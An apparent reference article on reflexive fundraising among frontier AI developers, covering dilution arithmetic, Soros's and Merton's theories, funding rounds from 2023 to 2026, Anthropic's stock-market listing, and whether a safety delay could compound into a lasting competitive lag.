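# Reflexive fundraising tied to perceived frontier rank among AI developers

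## How AI developers raise money, and what reflexivity means

Reflexive fundraising is a loop in which investors fund an AI developer because they believe it leads its rivals, and the money then helps make that belief true. The idea concerns frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Google can pay for this work largely from the profits of its other businesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI have had to raise money from outside. Perceived frontier rank would drive the loop. This is where investors believe a developer stands against its rivals in model capability, whether or not they are right.

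Suppose a developer plans to start a large training run in January, finish it in May and raise money in June. In December its safety staff ask to delay the run by two months so they can tighten security and complete their tests, and management agrees. In June the company has only its old model to show, and a rival may have released a better one. Investors may not mind, since two months is short and customers are still paying. Or they may decide that the company has fallen behind and offer a lower price for its shares, leaving it with less to spend on chips than the rival has. The company could then stay behind for longer than two months. The outcome depends on how badly the company needs the money, how investors arrive at a price, and what they accept as evidence that a developer is ahead.

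### Why the money has to come early

A developer needs computing power ("compute") both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. Training is expensive, and the developer pays for it months before the new model earns anything. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving existing customers. (An S-1 is the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public.) Revenue in the same period was $16.28 billion. About 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

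The companies that sell compute want firmer promises. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent a set amount of computing power over several years, and Anthropic must pay much of what it has committed even if its customers use little. Kahn puts its commitments at no less than $475 billion for cloud services, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. A month earlier, Dina (2026) wrote in *We must pay Google the difference* that Anthropic had $518 billion in commitments it largely could not cancel. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describe a less rigid agreement with SpaceX, which runs through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month but which either side can cancel.

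Anthropic could get through a bad quarter for fundraising. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. But $131 billion covers little more than a quarter of the cloud commitments alone. The rest has to come from growth in customer revenue, and if growth falls short, the company must find investors or lenders, or renegotiate the commitments.

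### The terms of a funding round

Larch, an invented company, has annualized revenue of $5 billion (its latest monthly revenue times twelve). It has committed to spending $30 billion on compute over five years, or $6 billion a year, so its compute bill already exceeds its revenue. It wants to raise $10 billion by selling new shares.

If investors think Larch leads the field, they might value the existing company at $90 billion. Adding the new money gives a post-money valuation of $100 billion. Dilution, the share of the company that existing owners give up, is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, or 10% here. The revenue multiple, the valuation divided by annualized revenue, is 20. If investors instead think Larch has fallen behind, they might value the existing company at $40 billion, even with the same revenue and compute bill.

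| | Investors think Larch leads | Investors think Larch lags |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $90 billion | $40 billion |
| New money | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Dilution | 10% | 20% |
| Revenue multiple | 20 | 10 |
| Most Larch can raise if owners will sell only 10% | $10 billion | about $4.4 billion |

Cost of capital is what a company gives up, in ownership, interest or conditions, for each dollar it raises. Larch's rises from 1% to 2% of the company per billion dollars. The last row matters most for the loop because owners who refuse to sell more than a tenth of the company would raise less than one year's payment under the compute commitment.

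Dilution makes existing owners poorer only when investors undervalue the company. If Larch is worth $40 billion, selling a fifth of the enlarged company for $10 billion is a fair trade. If Larch is really worth $90 billion, the new shareholders have paid $10 billion for a fifth of something worth $100 billion, and the old owners are $10 billion poorer. Founders can also keep control despite dilution. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company of its co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells.

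Some of the money is supplier financing, which is investment, credit or guarantees from the chip and cloud companies that sell the developer its compute. If a cloud company puts up $4 billion of Larch's $10 billion, it gets shares and a customer that will spend much of the money on its servers, so it may accept a price that a pension fund would refuse. Such financing has limits, and the analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* asks how many more of these deals Anthropic can make if it relies on the big cloud companies "as a bank".

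### How one round sets up the next

Investors in young companies usually provide money in stages, which is called staged financing. The company raises enough for the next year or two, then shows what it has done with the money when it seeks more. Investors can stop funding the company at any stage, and if things go well, the company can sell its later shares at a higher price.

The valuation set in each round becomes the starting point for negotiating the next. Once Larch has sold shares at a $100 billion valuation, a later round at $150 billion looks like progress and one at $70 billion looks like failure, even though $70 billion might have seemed a triumph two years before. A lower share price also makes employees who take part of their pay in shares poorer and easier for rivals to hire. Earlier investors often have contracts that entitle them to extra shares if the price falls, which dilutes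 everyone else further. Managers therefore have good reason not to raise money just after bad news, and a training delay three months before a round is a bigger problem than the same delay three months after one.

Pricing from the last round carries over to the stock market. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) compares a possible listing at $2 trillion, or 42.6 times the annualized revenue Anthropic stated in May, with the 20.5 times that investors paid in its last private round. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicts that Anthropic's disclosed gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, will become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares, so news about one developer can move another's price.

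### Reflexivity

On the usual view of markets, all this bargaining is price discovery. Buyers and sellers pool what they know, and the price settles near their best estimate of what the company is worth. Capital Gains' *George Soros' Theory of Reflexivity* illustrates this textbook view with a company that earns $1 a share and trades at $15. For the stock to reach $20, the company's earnings or prospects would have to change. On this view, the business affects the price, but the price doesn't determine what gets built, because a company with a good use for money can raise it at a fair price.

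The investor George Soros has disputed this since *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). In a newspaper letter, *My Market Theory?*, Soros (2001) complained that both sides in the debate over efficient markets treated stock prices as passive reflections of the underlying business, when prices also change the fortunes of companies. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) explains the idea more fully. People in a market try to understand the situation, which Soros calls the cognitive function, and also act on it for their own ends, which he calls the manipulative function. Their understanding is always partial or biased, and because they act on that understanding, their errors affect the situation they are trying to understand. Markets, in his words, "can affect the future earnings flows they are supposed to reflect".

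One way reflexivity works is through the sale of new shares. The mailing-list post *Mr Soros on reflexivity* reproduces a passage in which Soros picks out two stock-market cases from his book, the conglomerates of the late 1960s and the real estate investment trusts of the early 1970s. For example, a trust might have 100 shares with $10 of assets behind each, and investors who expect it to grow might pay $20 a share. If the trust sells them 100 new shares for $2,000, its 200 shares have $3,000 of assets behind them, or $15 each. Assets per share have risen by half, although the trust's lending has not improved. The growth appears to prove the investors right, and they may then pay even more, until the trust runs out of buyers willing to pay a premium.

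An AI developer that sells shares at a high price gets the same lift, but it spends the money on compute, which can produce a better model. The improvement is therefore not necessarily an accounting artefact.

Soros distinguishes negative feedback, which brings beliefs and facts closer together and so corrects itself, from positive feedback, which drives them further apart. In positive feedback, a real trend and a mistaken belief about it strengthen each other until the gap between them becomes too wide to ignore. The process then reverses, usually faster. Positive feedback differs slightly from the loop proposed for AI developers, in which capital moves the facts towards the belief. Both can happen together, if money improves a developer's models but investors' expectations rise faster.

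The sociologist Robert Merton had described a similar idea decades earlier. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells of an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. Merton's definition requires that the belief be false at the start and that people's response make it true. Soros's reflexivity requires neither. The belief may be roughly right to begin with, and it influences events without determining them, while events keep influencing the belief. Fundraising by AI developers fits Soros's idea better in this respect, since investors who back the apparent leader are often backing the real one. Merton's version describes a narrower and more troubling case, in which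 a developer falls behind because investors wrongly believed it already had. Merton also mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

Soros's theory has a poor standing among economists, and he concedes that by the philosopher Karl Popper's standards of testability both it and the efficient-market view are pseudo-scientific. The theory describes a mechanism that can operate, but only evidence from a given market can show how strong it is there. *Reflexivity unpacked* adds that Soros largely ignores how shared stories shape beliefs when people are uncertain, a serious omission for an industry in which a few investors read the same news about the same few companies. Mistakes can also last longer in private funding rounds than on the stock exchange, because prices are set months apart and outsiders who think a valuation is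 absurd usually have no way to bet against it.

Both price discovery and reflexivity are consistent with a lower valuation in June after the postponed training run. Under price discovery, the price falls by as much as the delay hurts future earnings, with no further effect. Under reflexivity, the lower price does further harm because the developer can buy less compute with the money it raises. A fall in valuation after a delay is therefore weak evidence for the loop; the evidence also has to show that the fall then slowed the developer down.

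### How investors judge who is ahead

True capability is what a developer's best models can do, including models it has not released. Investors see only part of it and have to infer the rest from indirect evidence.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are the most direct of these, though developers choose which scores to advertise and can tune their models to well-known tests. Preference rankings come from users who compare two models' answers, often without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. These rankings measure what people like, which may not be what is correct on hard technical work. Launches draw the most attention and are easy to date. When well-known researchers move between companies, that carries some information too, because staff have seen the unreleased models, but people also move for pay or over disagreements.

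Revenue share is harder to fake and slower to change, but it depends on accounting methods. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes its headline figures larger than those of companies that report net. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud partner that keeps $20, the gross method counts $100 and the net method counts $80, so a developer that reports net can show a fifth less revenue than one with identical sales that reports gross.

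Opinion about models appears to affect opinion about price. When Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, traders on prediction markets marked down its expected value by only about 4%. Mowshowitz attributes the small drop to traders already knowing that its models had been through a rough patch against OpenAI's, though this is one commentator's reading of a single price movement. Valuations can also be treated as evidence of rank. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) lists Anthropic's higher valuation among the signs that the former underdog had moved ahead. An investor who reasons this way is treating other investors' beliefs as facts about the company.

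Professional analysts look at more than rank. PitchBook scores frontier developers on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, the durability of their competitive advantages and their independence in compute, with no separate category for model capability. A developer could fall a few months behind on benchmarks with little effect on its score.

A safety delay would affect these signs at different speeds. The missing launch is visible at once and benchmark scores go stale within weeks, but revenue may hold up for months if customers are content with the current model. Investors also cannot easily tell whether a developer postponed a training run out of caution or because something had gone wrong with it. The developer can announce its reason, but a company whose run had failed would have a strong incentive to claim caution too.

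## The large funding rounds of 2023 to 2026

The largest private financing of a frontier developer was about $10 billion in 2023 and $122 billion in 2026. Such headline figures can be misleading because companies often announce money that investors have promised but not yet paid, and sometimes count the same promise in two announcements. Journalists also mix post-money valuations with pre-money ones, which exclude the new money.

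The table gives the main mega-rounds (single private financings of $1 billion or more) and two stock-market listings. "Reported" marks figures that came from the press rather than the company.

| Date | Developer | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead or main investors | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 | OpenAI | $10 billion (reported) | $29 billion (reported) | Microsoft | Under $1 billion |
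| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | $1.25 billion | Not announced | Amazon | Not announced |
| May 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | $24 billion | Valor, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | Not announced |
| Sept 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion | $5 billion (reported) | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | None |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital | About $4 billion |
| Nov 2024 | Anthropic | $4 billion | Not announced | Amazon | About $1 billion |
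| Dec 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | $45–50 billion (reported) | Valor, Sequoia, Fidelity | Not announced |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | About $1 billion (start of 2025) |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | About $4 billion (end of 2024) |
| July 2025 | Thinking Machines | $2 billion | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | None |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | Over $5 billion |
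| Sept 2025 | Mistral | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML | Not announced |
| Jan 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | About $230 billion (reported) | Valor, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority | Not announced |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion (committed) | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | $24 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Over $47 billion |
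| June 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI (listing) | $85.7 billion | $1.77 trillion | Public investors | Mostly from other businesses |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion to follow (reported) | $1.25 trillion (reported, may be pre-money) | Not announced | About $50 billion (reported) |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic (listing) | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Public investors and seven technology companies | About $67 billion (third quarter times four) |

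### 2023 and 2024: cloud companies as investors

Microsoft called its January 2023 investment in OpenAI a multiyear, multibillion-dollar deal and gave no exact amount. Press reports put it at $10 billion and valued OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money. The news site Semafor later reported that much of the investment took the form of credits for Microsoft's cloud service and that only a fraction had arrived as cash. A developer can use cloud credits to train models, but not to pay salaries or buy services from a rival cloud company.

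Anthropic began 2023 with more conventional funding, a $450 million round in May in which investors led by the venture firm Spark Capital bought shares for cash. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, of which the data site Kando lists $1.25 billion as the initial investment. Google promised up to $2 billion in October. Amazon paid the rest of its $4 billion in March 2024 and committed another $4 billion that November. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) puts Anthropic's total funding at about $11 billion by the end of that year, so Amazon's $8 billion would be most of it.

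Amazon and Google made much of this investment through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares later. Notes let a developer and its investor put off agreeing on what the company is worth, but they can produce a large accounting loss if the share price rises sharply. If a developer borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into a fixed number of shares, and the shares triple in price, it owes something worth $3 billion and must record a $2 billion loss, although no cash has left the company. Mowshowitz gives this explanation for Anthropic's $80 billion "loss" in the first half of 2026, and adds that the notes had in effect already converted. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that some of its notes became preferred stock, which has priority over ordinary shares, around the time of Anthropic's February 2026 round.

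OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 also used convertible notes. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and investors' profits were capped. Conversion depended on the company changing that structure, and investors could reopen the terms if it didn't do so within two years. The round valued OpenAI at $157 billion post-money, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

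xAI, the developer that Elon Musk founded in 2023, raised $6 billion twice in 2024. It announced a post-money valuation only for the first of these rounds.

### 2025: larger rounds, paid in stages

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025. OpenAI was to receive $10 billion first and the rest by the end of the year, but SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by then. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. That month, its current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of their own shares at a $500 billion valuation. The sale is not in the table because none of the money went to OpenAI, but it gave investors a new price to refer to between rounds.

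Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, according to Fast Company Middle East. In September, it announced a $13 billion Series F at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). The investment firm ICONIQ led the round, and the other investors were mostly venture firms, large fund managers, and pension or sovereign funds. In the same announcement, Anthropic said its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by August.

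xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March in an exchange of shares. Musk put the value of xAI at $80 billion and of X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. Because Musk controlled both companies, these prices carry less information than a price that an outside investor has paid. In July xAI raised $10 billion, half of it by borrowing and half by selling shares.

Mistral, based in Paris, raised €105 million in June 2023, weeks after its founding and before it had released a model. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. Of that round, €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

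Several other start-ups raised far more than Mistral's first round before they had a product, revenue or a released model on which investors could base a valuation. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months and reportedly raised $2 billion more in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. Thinking Machines, the start-up of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation and released its first product that October. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion.

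### The private rounds of 2026

In January 2026 two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong a day apart. Each raised roughly $0.6 billion, less than a thirtieth of the $20 billion that xAI announced the same week. In February SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in another exchange of shares, which reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. After that xAI no longer raised money under its own name. SpaceX went public in June, raising $85.7 billion at a $1.77 trillion valuation, according to eWeek's *Claude's Maker Could Pull Off the Biggest IPO in History, Surpassing SpaceX*. Rockets and satellite internet account for much of that value, so the listing doesn't show how investors valued xAI.

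On 12 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion in its Series G at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, was one of the two lead investors and had also made a significant investment in the Series F (GIC, 2026). MGX of Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek also took part. Some of the $30 billion was money that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised.

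OpenAI's funding round grew from $110 billion when it was announced in February to $122 billion when it closed on 31 March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion of the first $110 billion as coming from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that part, the round comes to $87 billion.

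OpenAI (2026) described the $122 billion as "committed capital". It had also raised over $3 billion from individual investors through banks, the first time it had opened a round to them. OpenAI said its revenue was $2 billion a month and that it had expanded a bank credit line to about $4.7 billion without borrowing any of it. The credit line is separate from the $122 billion.

Anthropic followed on 28 May with its Series H, announcing $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that, so the new commitments came to $50 billion. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined as investors. The share marketplace Forge Global lists only $41.29 billion in *Anthropic stock*, under the label "Series H-1", so anyone adding up rounds from data sites could easily miss the rest.

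Mowshowitz puts the total Anthropic had raised before its listing at $141 billion. That is about $18 billion more than the sum of its four rounds in 2025 and 2026 and the $11 billion it raised earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from supplier investments that Anthropic never included in a lettered round.

OpenAI began talks about another round in September, and its asking price changed several times. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, relays a report that investors had offered $1.2 trillion and OpenAI wanted at least $1.5 trillion. Dina calls $1.5 trillion roughly double OpenAI's last valuation of $730 billion, but that was the March valuation before the new money was added. Including that money, the March round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so $1.5 trillion would have been a rise of at most 76% for investors who bought then.

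By the end of September, the reported goal was $30 billion or more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, before new money. The target fell to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after reports in October that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, investors wired $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) quotes no exact valuation from the company, but Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said it was almost one and a half times the March figure. This fits the reported $1.25 trillion, which is 1.47 times the March valuation of $852 billion. None of these accounts makes clear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but with a round of at most $20 billion, the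 difference is less than 2%.

### Loans and conditional money from suppliers

By 2026 the companies that sold chips and cloud services to Anthropic were also lending it money and making investments that depended on its performance. Anthropic published many of the contracts, with prices and targets blacked out, alongside its S-1 in October.

The largest is an agreement under which Broadcom, a chip designer, will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that no cash changes hands when Anthropic issues a note. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, and the notes stand in for the quarterly rent. Interest runs at 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it.

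The agreement makes it easier for Anthropic to get chips before it has the cash to pay for them, but the debt grows whether or not the chips bring in revenue. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the private-share broker Augment, also mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that banks were offering to other lenders.

Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic came with conditions. Google can tie $30 billion to targets for Anthropic's revenue. In April 2026, Amazon added $5 billion to its earlier $8 billion, and it could add up to $20 billion more, depending on how much computing capacity comes into use. Some of Anthropic's funding therefore depends on its sales and its use of its investors' products, neither of which measures model capability.

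### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the US securities regulator on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October. eWeek, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that the company's bankers had told investors it could raise more than $100 billion at a value near $2 trillion. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) began its roadshow, a series of meetings with potential investors, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. AI stocks were falling at the time, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, noted that even the top of the range was far below the earlier hopes.

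Demand was greater than that range suggested. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a CNBC report that institutions ordered about $400 billion of stock. Investors in a popular listing often order more shares than they expect to get, so the total probably overstates what they wanted to own. On 18 November, Anthropic set the price at $83 a share and increased the offer by 155 million shares to 980 million, selling all the extra shares itself (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares and kept the proceeds of nearly $2 billion.

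At the same time, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of shares, also at $83 each, in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), the purchase would go ahead only if the listing did. All seven buyers make chips or provide cloud services. They received Class N shares, which generally carry no votes and usually become ordinary Class A shares if the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

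Early coverage put the total for Anthropic's listing at $107.3 billion, but the final figure was $119.5 billion because the underwriters, the banks managing the listing, bought extra shares. Companies usually let underwriters do this at the listing price for a few weeks afterwards. Anthropic gave its banks 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares. They had not yet done so when newspapers reported the total on 19 November, but they had bought the full amount by the time the sale closed the next day.

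| | Shares | Proceeds at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering as priced on 18 November | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| **First published total** | **1,293 million** | **$107.3 billion** |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| **Final total** | **1,440 million** | **$119.5 billion** |

Those proceeds are before the banks' fees and other expenses. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, or $117.6 billion including the placement (Anthropic, 2026).

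Stanciuc called the listing the largest on record, with or without the placement. The public sale alone raised $81.3 billion, which rose to $93.5 billion after the banks used their option. If SpaceX raised $85.7 billion, the public sale alone was larger only with the option included. Stanciuc also cites Bloomberg's description of Anthropic as the first frontier AI lab to raise money on public markets. That description is accurate only if Zhipu and MiniMax are excluded as too far from the frontier, and SpaceX as mainly another kind of business.

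Anthropic's valuation at $83 a share was about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts both issued shares and those that employees and others have the right to receive later. That is 55% above May's $965 billion, but the share price rose only about 41%. New money explains most of the difference, because a 41% rise takes $965 billion to about $1.36 trillion, and adding the $117.6 billion of new money gives $1.48 trillion. The $1.5 trillion is therefore a post-money figure. Forge Global lists the May price as $589.01 a share, so a 41% rise to $83 implies that each old share was split into ten.

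Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They were at roughly $82 a few days later and above $110 on 1 December, around the time the company joined an index of very large companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If the number of shares was unchanged, the company would be worth about $2 trillion at $110 a share, the value its bankers had suggested before the roadshow.

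### What the developers gave up in each round

The table gives the dilution and revenue multiple for each round, calculated as in the Larch example.

| Round | Dilution | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oct 2024 | 4% | 39 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 6% | 62 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 13% | 75 |
| Anthropic, Sept 2025 | 7% | 37 |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | 8% | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 14% | 36 |
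| Anthropic, May 2026 | 7% | 21 |
| OpenAI, Nov 2026 (reported) | Up to 2% | 25 |
| Anthropic, Nov 2026 (listing) | 8% | 22 |

Anthropic sold 6% to 8% of the company in each round, even as the amount it raised grew from $3.5 billion to $117.6 billion. The share OpenAI sold varied more. Its March 2026 figure of 14% assumes that Amazon pays the conditional $35 billion, and would otherwise be about 11%. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation between March 2025 and May 2026, so its ratio of valuation to revenue fell from 62 to 21.

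The multiples for March 2025 are too high, because they use revenue from around the start of that year and both companies were growing quickly. Comparisons between the two developers are also rough, because Anthropic reports revenue gross, while the $50 billion for OpenAI in November 2026 is net of what its partners keep. With the same sales and valuation, OpenAI would therefore have a higher multiple.

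### How much of all venture funding went to a few developers

Crunchbase, which tracks investments in start-ups, publishes totals for venture funding worldwide. Comparing those totals with the rounds that the leading developers announced gives a rough measure of how concentrated venture funding was.

| Period | Worldwide venture funding | Leading developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $285 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection: about $18 billion | 6% |
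| 2024 | About $314 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: about $26 billion | 8% |
| 2025 | About $425 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: about $65 billion | 15% |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $300 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $172 billion | 57% |

AlgeriaTech's *The Largest Private Round in History*, which lists Crunchbase among its sources, reports that 81% of venture capital went to AI and 65% went to just four companies, apparently in the first quarter of 2026. The 65% includes Waymo, a driverless-taxi business owned by Google's parent, as well as the three frontier developers, which received 57%.

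The jump in 2026 partly reflects timing and definition. The 2026 figure covers a single quarter, and OpenAI's $122 billion round closed on the last day of that quarter. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion would lower the three developers' share to about 52%. Much of the rest of the round came from Nvidia and SoftBank, which are not venture funds and might never have put that money into ordinary start-ups. A venture fund that invests in OpenAI has less to invest elsewhere, but a cloud or chip company's investment in a large customer does not necessarily leave less for a biotechnology start-up.

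## The view that rank, funding and compute reinforce one another

Reflexive fundraising could help explain why three developers raised more than half of the world's venture funding in early 2026. It would also hurt a developer that fell behind, even if it fell behind because it had paused to make its models safer.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic was already arguing in 2023 that an early lead would last. It was raising its Series C that spring, and TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years, take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces TechCrunch's description of the main project, a "frontier model" provisionally named Claude-Next. Anthropic wanted it to be ten times as capable as the best AI at the time and expected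 to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months.

TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* reports that, under Anthropic's plan, training would take about 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) on clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic wrote that such models could start to automate large parts of the economy. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

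The prediction doesn't specify what would keep the leaders ahead. Their models might help build the next ones or bring in more revenue, or the leaders might find it easier to raise money. In each case, an investor in 2023 who accepted the prediction would conclude that there were only a few more chances to back a winner, and that a company that couldn't afford to build the models of 2025 and 2026 might never be worth much. Investors who believed this would put their money into the likely leaders and avoid everyone else, which would help make the prediction come true.

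A pitch deck is a sales document, and start-ups often promise more than they expect to deliver. Anthropic raised its $5 billion within two years, but most of the money came from Amazon, which also wanted a large customer for its cloud business.

So far no developer has become impossible to catch. Anthropic had about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2025 and, by its own count, had overtaken it by May 2026, before its models had problems in the third quarter. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, gives a reason the contest may stay open. Industries that need a lot of capital tend to have room for several big companies, and cloud computing supports three with double-digit market shares. A few developers could still pull away from the rest as a group. The day after TechCrunch's story, VentureBeat connected it with fears of "industrial capture", in which a handful of people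 and corporations control a large share of the resources behind AI.

Anthropic was far richer when it published its prospectus in October 2026, but it still presented frontier progress as essential to its business. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Anthropic will also need a great deal of money for compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud alone had risen by almost $7 billion since the version published a week earlier. The cash Anthropic held in June and the proceeds of its listing would cover little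 more than a quarter of the total. The payments are spread over about two decades, so revenue could pay for the rest. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that the prospectus does not show whether revenue will grow fast enough. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has already ordered.

More than 80% of that revenue in the third quarter came from models that Anthropic had released in the previous six months. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes the company as in a "rapid race against churn", meaning the loss of customers. But many customers switch to the newest Claude model when it appears and might otherwise have kept paying for the old one, so a delay of a few months wouldn't necessarily put most of the company's revenue at risk.

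Anthropic also tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. Its directors can therefore accept a financial loss for the sake of safety, but nobody has to finance the company afterwards.

### The race for investors' money

Some critics see the competition for capital itself as dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of unconstrained companies racing to win market share and "attract investor cash", and calls this "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

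Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks Amodei puts business first, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that hindered it.

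The decision to go public is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. A company with another $117.6 billion can more easily delay a model. But it now has shareholders who can see the price of their investment every day, even if they can't outvote the founders.

Karpf describes a race in which a developer that stops for two months falls about two months behind. That may be enough to discourage caution. If rank, funding and compute reinforce one another, a pause would set the developer back further, by an amount that depends on how strongly each affects the next.

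### From a safety delay to a longer lag

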